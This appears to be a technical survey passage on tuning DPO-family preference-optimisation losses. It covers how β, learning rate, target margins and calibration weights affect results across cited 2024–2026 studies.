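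#### How much a wrong β costs

Knowing the best β doesn't show how much performance a nearby value would lose, but Gorbatovski and colleagues' SimPO runs on Llama 8B give some indication. They tried only one learning rate there, so the three best runs must have used three different values of β, spanning at least a factor of four on that grid. Those three runs had an average length-controlled win rate of 27.0%, against 27.7% for the best run, and the benchmark's standard error was about 0.8 points. SimPO was therefore fairly insensitive to β near its optimum, at least when the target margin rose in proportion to β, as it did in these runs.

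For the other losses, the three best configurations could differ in β, learning rate or both. DPO's top three averaged 26.2%, and its best scored 26.8%. ORPO was more sensitive to these settings, with a best run of 28.3% and an average of 24.4% for the next two.

A β far from the optimum can greatly reduce the win rate. ASFT, like ORPO, is an odds-based loss that originally had no β, which is equivalent to β = 1, but it scores each answer separately. On summaries, ASFT raised the supervised model's win rate from 35.6% to 43.8% at β = 1, and to 87.2% at the best β, 0.001. Tuning β added 7.0 points for ORPO on the same task. On Llama 8B chat, it added 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

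Gorbatovski and colleagues selected the learning rate for each loss at β = 1, so the comparison didn't put the untuned version at a disadvantage. Most tuned losses exceeded a 90% win rate on summaries, so a method can be easy to tune well and still fail badly at its default setting.

#### The ratio of learning rate to β

A higher learning rate and a smaller β both let the policy move further, so their ratio roughly measures how aggressive a run is. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted chat scores against this ratio, each method's pattern looked similar for Llama 3B and 8B apart from small shifts.

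The ratio doesn't transfer so well between tasks. For DPO, the best ratio was 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ on Llama 8B chat and 5 × 10⁻⁶ on Qwen 7B mathematics, a 67-fold difference. The best β varied 33-fold across the six setups. The ratio may help when moving a recipe to a larger model on the same data, but it doesn't remove the need for a sweep.

### Three sweeps from 2026 that seem to disagree

#### A narrow optimum on Olmo 3

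Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained a supervised 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002 and averaged the scores from 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO's average score was highest near β = 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values, with almost all of its performance lost at 0.002. Scores declined in all four categories.

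The results average three runs with different seeds, though Dutulescu and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation. More importantly, the sweep used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate in the paper's main DPO baseline and ten times the highest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried. The higher learning rate may explain much of the apparent disagreement about DPO's best β. The ratio of learning rate to β at the Olmo optimum is 5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the best ratio on Llama 8B chat, 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, even though the two values of β differ sevenfold.

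The ratio could also explain why DPO collapsed in one sweep and not visibly in the other. At β = 0.002 the Olmo run had a ratio of 5 × 10⁻³, five times the highest ratio among the DPO runs in the Llama grid. The models, data and benchmarks also differed, so the match between the best ratios may be a coincidence. But the narrow optimum was found at only one, fairly high learning rate, and a sweep at 2 × 10⁻⁶ might well find a broader optimum at a lower β.

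GAW-PO, the method the paper introduces, reduces the penalty on some tokens of the rejected answer. Its average score rose from 42.0 to 47.8 when β was lowered from 0.1 to 0.002. In the paper's main comparison, GAW-PO at β = 0.1 beat DPO by 1.0 point, so changing β made about six times as much difference as changing the method. The best β was again at the edge of the grid.

#### Noisy pairs and a very large β

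*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) found the opposite trend, with DPO improving as β rose from 0.1 to 5. The paper tested whether a model can learn from questions it already answers correctly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote eight solutions to each of a set of easy addition and subtraction problems, and the researchers kept the problems where all eight were correct. The same model then judged the solutions in pairs, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

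Every run in the table used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and four epochs. The researchers tested the trained models on 200 harder problems, with eight attempts at each. The last two columns give the average share of correct attempts and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Model | β | Correct attempts (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | none | 10.63 | 51.50 |
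| DPO | 0.1 | 5.06 | 26.00 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 6.50 | 31.00 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 8.75 | 38.00 |
| DPO | 2 | 12.81 | 52.00 |
| DPO | 5 | 13.56 | 53.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 14.62 | 51.00 |

At the usual default of β = 0.1, DPO halved the base model's accuracy. Accuracy rose substantially and consistently as β increased from 0.1 to 2, but the difference between β = 2 and β = 5 is too small to interpret on 200 problems. Even the best DPO run scored below a model trained with supervised fine-tuning on correct attempts.

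Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a large β to noisy labels. On these problems, the self-judge's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much stronger model, Qwen3-30B. Four passes through such pairs let the policy memorise arbitrary preferences. At β = 5, a pair's sigmoid factor falls to 0.1 once the margin reaches 0.44 nats, compared with 22 nats at β = 0.1. The large β therefore stops most of the learning from each pair very early, which is useful when the label contains little information.

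That explanation is plausible, but every run used the same noisy pairs, so the sweep doesn't test it directly. Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate might have protected the model just as well. The 5 × 10⁻⁶ rate was already the lowest in Hiss and colleagues' wider search. A direct test would repeat the sweep with pairs ranked by the stronger judge and check whether the best β falls.

They also cite *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) as a case where DPO needed strong regularisation. Tulu 3 uses a β of 5, but it divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. For two answers of 200 tokens each, that is equivalent to a β of 0.025 without the division, which is fairly weak regularisation for DPO.

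#### A classification task where β hardly mattered

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. With one run per setting, accuracy was 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. The standard error on the 40,430 development examples is about 0.15 points, more than twice the 0.06-point spread across settings.

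There is good reason to expect this insensitivity. The preferred answer is the correct label, the rejected answer is the wrong label, and the loss as Feng and Yang write it has no reference policy. With only two labels, the difference in their log-probabilities is the classifier's ordinary score z, so the loss is −log σ(βz), which at β = 1 is exactly the supervised loss. Changing β rescales the score, but accuracy depends only on whether z is positive.

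The sweep also covered only a fivefold range, began from a model that had finished nine epochs of supervised training, and used a learning rate chosen beforehand at β = 0.2. It shows that β can be unimportant in a two-label classifier, but it is weak evidence about open-ended generation, where training on preference pairs can move probability to answers outside the data.

#### What else differed

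The next table lists some of the differences behind these results. Training an adapter usually needs a higher learning rate than training the full model.

| Sweep | Source of labels | Weights trained | Learning rate at best β | β tried | Best β for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B chat | GPT-4 ratings | Full | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues, Olmo 7B | Olmo 3's preference dataset | Full | 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 to 0.2 | About 0.02 |
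| Hiss and colleagues, Qwen 1.7B | The model's own judgments | Adapter | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 5 | 5 |
| Feng and Yang, GPT-2 | Correct and incorrect class labels | Full | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2, within noise |

The Llama sweep stopped at β = 0.1, where the Qwen sweep began, so neither range included the other model's best value. If Hiss and colleagues had searched only the range used for Llama, they would probably have concluded that DPO always damages the model on these data.

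### What seems to move the optimum

None of these studies varied one suspected cause at a time and retuned β at each step, so the evidence for each cause comes mostly from comparisons in which something else also changed.

Label quality appears to have the largest effect. Separately from the self-judged sweep, Hiss and colleagues trained DPO on harder problems, pairing correct preferred solutions with wrong rejected ones. With the self-judge choosing among the solutions, accuracy reached 34.9%, compared with 30.2% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO was thus useful on this task when the labels were reliable. If labels are nearly random, a large β limits the damage, but better labels are likely to help more than further tuning.

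In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that pairs of answers close in quality worked better with a small β, and pairs far apart in quality with a large one. They argue that a close pair with a correct label is informative, so the policy should learn more from it. The self-judged arithmetic solutions were also close in quality, since all of them were correct, but their labels were unreliable and the best β was large. A developer can't tell from small reward gaps alone whether the labels are reliable.

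**Larger models** probably tolerate a smaller β. In the *Scaling Laws* sweep, the smallest model drifted furthest at a given β. In the table from Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best β fell from 0.01 to 0.003 between Llama 3B and 8B on chat, and from 0.1 to 0.05 between Qwen 7B and 14B on mathematics. The best β for IPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO fell or stayed the same, but ORPO's rose in both comparisons. The best learning rate also changed in many of these cases, so model size may not explain the whole shift.

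**The task** changed DPO's best β, which was five times higher for summaries than for chat on the same Llama 3B base model. Answer length is one possible reason. The margin Δ is a sum over tokens, so long chat answers can reach larger margins than short summaries, and a smaller β keeps βΔ in the same range. But worked mathematical solutions are also long, and DPO's best β was higher for them than for chat. The mathematics runs used a different model family, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

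**The reference policy** also affects what a given β does. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO was sensitive to β and that a stronger reference could help, but only if it was similar to the model being trained. When the reference differs from the model's starting point, the margin no longer starts at zero. Some pairs can start nearly saturated and others with a strongly negative margin, and β multiplies both margins. A β tuned with the usual reference may therefore weight the same pairs quite differently after the reference changes.

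A smaller change to the reference model seems to matter less. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 8B references on between 1% and 100% of a supervised dataset and reused the settings tuned on the full dataset. With about 10% of the data, each method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. The old β therefore still worked with a somewhat weaker reference, although the experiment didn't check whether another value would have been better.

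### Adapting β during training

If the best β depends on the pairs, a single value for the whole dataset is a compromise. Several methods let β vary by batch, pair or token. These methods can improve results, but they still need a starting value or a rule for setting β, and usually both.

#### β-DPO: one value per batch

β-DPO sets a new value for each batch:

β_batch = β₀·[1 + a·(M − M₀)].

Here M is the batch's average implicit reward gap, β₀Δ, M₀ is a running average of that gap over earlier batches, and a controls how strongly β responds. The larger a batch's average gap is relative to M₀, the larger its β. The method also samples pairs within each batch and is less likely to select those with gaps far from M₀.

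With invented values of β₀ = 0.1, a = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, a batch with an average margin of 15 nats has M = 1.5 and gets a β of 0.13. To bring β down to 0.01, M would have to be 1.5 below its running average, M₀. M can't stay that far below M₀ for long, because the running average would soon fall too.

Over a whole run, β therefore stays near β₀. If a developer sets β₀ to 0.1 on a task where DPO needs 0.003, β-DPO won't find the right level. Random batches of 128 pairs also tend to have similar average gaps, so the rule has little variation to use. β-DPO can help with differences between batches, but results still depend on the overall level of β, and the developer also has to choose the speed of the running average, the strength of the filter and a.

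Unreliable labels could also cause the rule to set β too low. If the model has difficulty separating contradictory pairs, their reward gaps stay small, and a batch containing many of them gets a smaller β. The arithmetic sweep suggests that such pairs need a larger β.

#### ε-DPO: one value per pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced ε-DPO in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. It gives each pair either the current β, a slightly smaller one, β/(1 + ε), or a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε). To avoid training three models, it estimates the policy under each penalty by moving the current policy's token scores slightly away from the reference or towards it. If a weaker penalty would increase the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and a stronger one would reduce it, the pair gets the smaller β. If the effects are reversed,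 it gets the larger one. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

Unlike β-DPO, this rule can move β far from its starting value. If we ignore a normalising term, moving the policy away from the reference by a fraction ε changes the log-probability gap by εΔ, so the rule mostly lowers β for pairs with a positive margin and raises it for pairs with a negative one. If three quarters of the pairs have positive margins and ε is 0.01, the average β falls by about 0.5% per step, which compounds to a roughly tenfold drop over the 478 steps of one UltraFeedback epoch at a batch size of 128. With ε = 0.005, the drop would be only about threefold.

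This calculation is simplified, and the normalising term could slow the drift or reverse it for some pairs. But it shows how sensitivity can shift from the starting β to ε, the number of steps and the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, which together affect the final β. The rule also does not directly measure answer quality. If the model memorises bad labels, its margins on them will be positive, which tends to lower β and let it memorise more.

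SP^2DPO avoids that feedback by using a language model's analysis to set each pair's β before training. Its results depend on how good that analysis is and how the developer converts it into β values.

#### Weights for each token

GAW-PO keeps one β but gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues compare this to giving each rejected token its own coefficient, β times the weight, though they note that this isn't an exact derivation. Before training, they calculate how closely each rejected token's gradient matches the gradients for preferred answers. A close match suggests that penalising the token would also damage useful behaviour, so the token gets a lower weight.

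Dutulescu and colleagues swept β over the same values for DPO and GAW-PO at the same learning rate, and GAW-PO remained stable where DPO collapsed. This is the most relevant test of robustness for an adaptive method. A better score at only one starting β is much weaker evidence, because the fixed-β baseline might have done as well at another value.

In a control experiment, most of this stability remained without adaptive weights. At β = 0.002, giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average score of 45.7, against 47.8 for the gradient-based weights and 44.5 for random ones. DPO, which gives every token a weight of 1, had almost completely failed at that β. The gradient-based weights still helped, particularly on the HumanEval+ coding benchmark, where they scored 75.4% against 62.4% for uniform weights.

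The DPO loss suggests why one constant could help so much. If both answers lose 100 nats of log-probability, the ordinary margin stays the same, but with a weight of 0.489 on the rejected answer it falls by about 51 nats, so the loss increases. The constant therefore discourages the policy from making both answers less likely, which β alone can't do. It is also another coefficient to tune, and Dutulescu and colleagues tested only one value, the average of their learned weights.

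## Setting a target margin

Researchers use "margin" for two different things in DPO-family losses. In IPO, the margin is a finite target, 1/(2β), and the loss penalises a pair for overshooting it. In SimPO, and in DPO with an offset, the margin is a constant γ, set separately from β, that the loss subtracts inside the sigmoid. This constant keeps a pair's gradient large for longer but never reverses it. SLiC's hinge loss lies between the two, because a pair's gradient is zero once the pair reaches the margin.

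### Targets, stops and shifts

The table gives the slopes of four losses at β = 0.1. Training widens Δ where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. The last two columns give the Δ with the lowest average loss when the data contain many labels for the same pair.

| Loss | Slope at 0 nats | At 8 nats | At 20 nats | Best Δ if 73% prefer y_w | Best Δ if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
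| IPO | −10 | +6 | +30 | 2.3 | 5 |
| SLiC, with a reference policy | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 or more |
| DPO | −0.050 | −0.031 | −0.012 | 10 | No limit |
| DPO with an offset of 1 | −0.073 | −0.055 | −0.027 | 16.5 | No limit |

Adding an offset γ changes DPO's slope to −β·σ(γ − βΔ), which is the plain DPO curve shifted right by γ/β nats. At β = 0.1 and γ = 1, a pair at 20 nats gets the gradient that plain DPO would give it at 10. The offset also raises the optimal margin for pairs with disputed labels. With the same settings, if 73% of labels prefer one response, the optimum rises from 10 nats to 16.5. When labels are unanimous, the optimum is still infinite, so an offset can't limit how far the policy drifts.

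When raters disagree about a pair, SLiC's best Δ is still 1/β, even if only 51% of them prefer y_w. IPO's best Δ is (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y_w, so it shrinks as the majority narrows. IPO therefore offers some protection against noisy labels that a hinge loss doesn't, provided the noise appears as conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs.

### IPO's target and its inverted β

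The slope of IPO's loss, 2Δ − 1/β, starts at −1/β, so lowering β makes the initial slope steeper, whereas in DPO it makes it shallower. Under SGD, going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.01 makes the first update ten times larger and moves the target from 5 nats to 50, so a learning rate that was safe at the first setting may be far too high at the second. Multiplying the loss by β fixes this. The slope becomes 2βΔ − 1, which starts at −1 for every β and still reaches zero at the same target. AdamW has much the same effect as this rescaling.

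In the sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO's best β corresponds to a target of 500 nats in all three chat setups and 100 nats for summaries. For mathematics, it corresponds to 10 nats with Qwen 7B and 100 nats with Qwen 14B. A target of 500 nats may be too far away to restrain the margin much. The largest mean margin in Kruzhilov's DPO runs was 152 nats, where IPO's slope would still be 70% of its starting value. If the chat runs had similar margins, their loss was nearly linear, and the learning rate and the length of the run were the main limits on the margin.

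Gradient clipping probably strengthened this effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues capped each batch's gradient norm at 2. With β = 0.001, the slope of IPO's loss starts at −1,000, so clipping probably reduced almost every batch's gradient to the same norm, whether or not its pairs had moved closer to the target.

### Sums or averages over tokens

The meaning of a β or a target depends on whether the code sums log-probabilities over an answer's tokens or averages them. Gorbatovski and colleagues list DPO, IPO and Cal-DPO among the methods that originally used sums, and SimPO, ORPO and ASFT among those that used averages. Training code may not follow the original paper, as with Tulu 3's averaged version of DPO. For IPO at β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats in total if the code sums. If it averages, the target is 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total when both answers are 200 tokens long.

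*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) converts a β for summed log-probabilities into one for averaged log-probabilities by multiplying it by a typical answer length. The median length was 364.5 tokens in the paper's HelpSteer3 training pairs and 272 in HelpSteer2, so β = 0.05 became 18.2 and 13.6 respectively. The two versions agree exactly only when both answers have the median length. For other pairs, averaging gives short answers more influence per token than summing does.

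Tuning each method separately leads to a similar gap in β. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tuned ordinary DPO and a version that averages over tokens and penalises changes in the two answers' combined probability. Across three models, the best β was 0.01 to 0.03 for DPO and 1 to 3 for the averaged version. The averaged version's best β was 33 to 300 times larger, although the added penalty may account for part of the difference.

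To check which convention a library uses, a developer can take a later checkpoint, add up one pair's token log-ratios by hand and compare the total with the logged margin, first dividing that margin by β if the logger includes it. The first logged training step won't work for this check because Δ starts at zero under both conventions.

### Why γ and β need a joint sweep

SimPO's loss for a pair with per-token margin m is log(1 + e^(γ − βm)). Its slope with respect to m is −β·σ(γ − βm), where the sigmoid is the pair's gradient weight. The weight is one half at the threshold m = γ/β. Pairs below the threshold get more than half the maximum gradient, and pairs above it get less. The next table gives the weight for three values of m.

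| β | γ | Threshold γ/β | Weight at m = 0 | At m = 0.5 | At m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The first two settings have the same threshold but train the policy differently. At β = 2 the weight declines gradually, and a pair at m = 1 still has about a third of the influence of a pair at m = 0. At β = 10 the weight drops steeply around the threshold. The weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a range of 4.4/β, which is 2.2 nats per token at β = 2 and 0.44 at β = 10. With a large enough β, SimPO is close to a hinge loss, which stops training on a pair once m reaches γ/β.

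If β rises from 2 to 10 while γ stays at 1, the weights fall off more sharply and the threshold γ/β also drops from 0.5 to 0.1, so a sweep over β at fixed γ can't separate the effects of these two changes on the score. A grid over β and γ/β is easier to interpret, because γ/β sets the margin at which a pair's gradient fades and β sets how abruptly it fades.

Fan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about joint tuning and give two arguments that the right γ also depends on the data. First, when two answers share most of their wording, the shared tokens need no separation, so the pair should need a smaller margin. Second, DPO with averaged log-probabilities has the loss −log σ(β(m − m_ref)), where m_ref is the reference policy's per-token gap. This is SimPO's loss with γ = βm_ref, which varies from pair to pair.

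That identity is a reason to let the margin vary, but it doesn't justify a single positive γ. In all four preference datasets that Fan and colleagues measured, the starting model's median gap rounded to zero. If that model were the reference, about half the pairs would get a negative margin.

### How results moved with γ

The SimPO paper (Meng et al., 2024) found that as γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Ranking accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose γ.

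Fan and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO at three values of γ, using pairs close in quality ("low gap") and pairs far apart in quality ("high gap"), with GPT-4 as judge. The table adds the threshold and gradient weight for each setting.

| Pairs | β | γ | γ/β | Weight at m = 0.5 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Low gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 46.94 |
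| Low gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 49.45 |
| High gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 31.46 |
| High gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 30.70 |
| High gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 30.16 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that γ matters much more on low-gap data. But they also used a different β for each kind of data, so the threshold γ/β ranged from 0.5 to 3 on low-gap pairs and only from 0.1 to 0.6 on high-gap pairs. The only collapse occurred on low-gap pairs at a threshold of 3, where almost no pair would saturate and the policy could keep drifting. High-gap pairs might also have collapsed at that threshold. The experiment is better evidence against very large values of γ/β than for a difference in how sensitive the two kinds of data are to γ.

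Later sweeps have found quite different best ratios. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 0.5 for Mistral 7B on chat, at β = 2. On mathematics, they report 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-14B, both at β = 20. A ratio of 0.5 puts the threshold where the preferred answer's tokens are on average (geometric mean) 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's. The factor is 2.2 for a ratio of 0.8 and 1.05 for a ratio of 0.05. At β = 20, a pair's weight drops from 0.9 to 0.1 within 0.22 nats per token, so the 14B model stopped learning from most pairs soon after ranking them correctly.

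The grids leave some doubt about all three ratios. The sweep for the 7B Qwen model went no lower than 0.1, while the one for the 14B model included 0.05 and smaller values, so the 16-fold difference may not be due to model size. For Mistral, the listed values of γ end at 1.0, which is the γ that a ratio of 0.5 implies at β = 2. If the list refers to γ itself, the best value was at the edge of the grid. A new sweep should probably start with ratios from about 0.05 to 1 and extend the range if the best one is at either end.

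Differences in notation can also make a borrowed setting wrong. Im and colleagues write SimPO's margin as β·γ, so their γ is the ratio that other papers call γ/β. Their best setting for Mistral-7B-Instruct was β = 3 and γ = 1.6, which means a threshold of 1.6 nats per token under their formula but 0.53 under the usual one. Their γ grid, 0.4 to 2.0, is plausible under either convention, so it is worth checking the code before reusing the numbers. For OLMo-7B-SFT, SimPO's best β, γ and learning rate were all the smallest values tried, and its length-controlled win rate was only 5.2%, against 9.0% for DPO.

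### Margins that differ between pairs

The best margin seems to depend on the data, so several methods set a separate margin for each preference pair. Some use extra annotations, and others use the model's own log-probabilities. These methods reduce tuning only if their own settings work across datasets without a new search, which is harder to achieve than outperforming a fixed margin on one dataset.

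#### Margins from annotated strength

DPO with an offset (ODPO) gives a pair a larger γ when raters preferred one answer more strongly. The HelpSteer datasets record this strength, k, on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues reproduced ODPO with an offset of 0.75k at β = 0.05, which adds 15 nats to the threshold for each step in strength. They also tested an offset of k, which adds 20 nats per step, and called this fixed-margin DPO.

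Their own method adds an estimate of how uncertain each prompt's preferences are. It gives every prompt a scale q between 0.5 and 2, which it uses in one of two ways. Here τ is the margin coefficient, normally 1, not Kruzhilov's stopping tolerance.

- The "advantage-only" version passes βΔ/q − τk to the sigmoid. The threshold is τkq/β, so for k = 2 and β = 0.05 it ranges from 20 to 80 nats depending on the prompt.
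- The "whole-residual" version passes (βΔ − τk)/q. The threshold stays at 40 nats, and q changes only how sharply the gradient fades around it.

Most prompts in these datasets have only one pair, which isn't enough to estimate a separate q for each prompt. So Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. They use each pilot to measure Δ on the group it wasn't trained on, then train a small network on all these measurements to predict q from the prompt. Pairs whose βΔ is below the margin raise the predicted q, and pairs above the margin lower it. They then freeze the network and train the final policy with its predictions.

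Another version of the whole-residual loss averages log-ratios over tokens. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on HelpSteer3. The first two results columns show win rates against DPO, judged by a reward model. The last shows the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Method | 400 prompts (%) | 800 prompts (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
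|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| Fixed-margin DPO | 58.1 | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| ODPO | 55.5 | 52.8 | 17.3 |
| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 | 15.3 |
| Whole-residual | 59.4 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
| Whole-residual, averaged, q fixed at 1 | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Whole-residual, averaged, learned q | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |

Strength margins alone had small and inconsistent effects. The learned scale made a larger difference. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the policy with learned q beat the one with q = 1 by 57.7% to 42.3%. Each policy came from a single training run, so the gap also includes run-to-run variation.

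The method has not yet been shown to reduce tuning. On HelpSteer2, the sequence-level whole-residual version won 54.5% of comparisons at τ = 0.5, 60.3% at τ = 1 and 54.2% at τ = 1.5, but 224 prompts are too few to establish that these rates differ. Khorasani and colleagues used the scale fitted at τ = 1 for all three values, which may have lowered the other two win rates.

The pilots also take a lot of compute. For the 8B model they took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final policy. The same compute would be enough for seven more complete DPO or SimPO runs, although developers can reuse the pilots for several variants. The published search grids include eight SimPO settings but no sweep of β for DPO. A comparison at equal total compute, with the baselines using their share to tune β and γ, would be more informative.

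#### Margins from the model's own probabilities

α-DPO starts from SimPO's γ and adjusts it for each pair with the help of a reference policy. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, it scored between 1.0 and 3.1 points above SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 across four setups. But it still needs a starting γ and a β, and it adds a coefficient α, so a developer has three values to tune instead of two.

γ-PO also adjusts the margin during training. In the version that Khorasani and colleagues reproduced, pairs with a larger implicit reward gap get a larger margin. With the base margin of 0.02 that they selected, however, their formula limits the adjustment to about 0.00004, which is negligible next to typical values of βΔ. This version is therefore almost exactly DPO, and its results say little about γ-PO.

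These results do indicate how noisy the comparisons are, though. With Llama 3.2 1B, this near-copy of DPO won 54.6% of comparisons against DPO on 800 prompts, with a 95% interval of 51.3% to 57.9%. On the other 400 prompts it won 47.3%. The interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, so small differences between runs could explain an advantage of a few points for any per-pair margin.

ξ-DPO makes the most direct attempt to remove the search. Fan and colleagues divide m by the absolute sum of the two answers' average log-probabilities, which cancels β and keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the worked pair the averages are −1.55 and −2.00, so the ratio is 0.45/3.55, or 0.13. The loss is the squared shortfall from a target ξ, with almost no gradient once a pair exceeds it. A single ξ serves the whole dataset, but the gap it requires in nats varies from pair to pair. At ξ = 0.35, the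 worked pair would need m to reach about 1.24 if the sum stayed the same.

The developer chooses ξ by measuring the ratio on every pair before training and taking a high quantile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model labelled the data and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. They therefore search two values of ξ, compared with 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. ξ-DPO still scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO in the four setups.

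Small changes in the quantile made little difference. On a dataset labelled by the strong reward model, the length-controlled win rate was 56.4% at the 90th percentile and 57.5% at the 95th. At the 99.9th percentile it fell to 19.2%, below the untrained model's 24.0%, and the trained model produced repetitive text.

A developer can't tell from the starting gaps which quantile is safe. Fan and colleagues used two Llama datasets whose gaps had nearly the same distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35, but set ξ to 0.90 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The two cases differed only in the reward model that produced the labels. A developer who doesn't know how the labels were made, or who has human labels, would still need to try both quantiles.

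Fan and colleagues also applied the rule to a new task, writing database queries. The 95th percentile gave ξ = 0.26, and the trained model answered 69.0% of test questions correctly, up from 51.0% before training. SimPO reached 68.7% with settings carried over from its original paper. The rule transferred well, but it saved no tuning on this task because SimPO's old settings also transferred well.

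When Fan and colleagues let ξ-DPO's squared loss penalise overshooting the target, as IPO does, the win rate on the second Llama dataset fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. Stopping the gradient completely at the target gave 57.2%. Pulling well-separated pairs back together was clearly harmful in ξ-DPO. However, IPO scored 40.6% on the same model and data, so a penalty for overshooting doesn't always lower the win rate this much. The damage probably also depends on where the target lies and how many pairs pass it during training.

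## Setting the strength of a calibration term

IPO, SimPO and DPO with an offset set a target for the gap between two answers. Cal-DPO adds a loss term that sets a target for each answer's own log-ratio, and the calibration strength c is the weight on that term. There is very little evidence on how to choose c. Xiao and colleagues fixed it at 1, and Gorbatovski and colleagues kept it at 1 when they swept β and the learning rate.

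### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for three different properties of a trained model, and a model can have one without the others.

| Kind of calibration | What should agree | Coefficients that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | An answer's log-ratio r and its true reward divided by β | β sets the target, c the strength |
| Preference | σ(βΔ) and the share of raters who prefer y_w | β and the label-smoothing weight ε |
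| Confidence | The model's confidence in its answers and how often they are correct | None directly, β indirectly |

Cal-DPO is about the reward scale. Its definition of calibration requires r = R(x, y)/β for every prompt and answer in the data.

Developers can check preference calibration on held-out pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short routine for reward models that sorts predicted probabilities into ten bins and compares each bin's average prediction with the observed share of positive labels. For DPO, the prediction is σ(βΔ). Developers first have to shuffle the order of the answers, because every label is positive if the preferred answer always comes first. The routine also skips predictions of exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(βΔ) rounds to 1 once βΔ passes about 17, so the routine would leave out the most confident predictions.

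β has a large effect on these predictions. At the mean margins that Kruzhilov measured, σ(βΔ) was 59% at β = 0.0025, 84% at β = 0.075 and 98% at β = 0.3. If raters agree on about 75% of such pairs, the lowest setting is underconfident and the highest is overconfident. A developer who only needs good predictions can fit a new multiplier for Δ after training, which leaves the policy unchanged.

### How Cal-DPO builds its loss

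As the worked pair showed, the DPO loss can fall while both answers lose probability. Its gradient pushes r_w up and r_l down equally hard. But the two answers share the model's weights and often much of their wording, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can lower the preferred answer's too.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7B Zephyr model on UltraFeedback with DPO, the margin kept growing while the preferred answers' log-ratios fell below zero. They argue that the lost probability goes to answers outside the data, and that this does the most harm in mathematics, where the preferred answer is often the correct one. Cal-DPO changes the loss in four steps.

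1. Remove β from the DPO loss, which leaves −log σ(Δ).
2. Add a squared penalty, (r − R/β)², for each answer.
3. Preference pairs come without true rewards, so set R to 1/2 for the preferred answer and −1/2 for the rejected one. The targets become 1/(2β) and −1/(2β).
4. Add the penalties to the preference term with a weight of 1.

With a free weight c, the loss is

−log σ(Δ) + c(r_w − 1/(2β))² + c(r_l + 1/(2β))².

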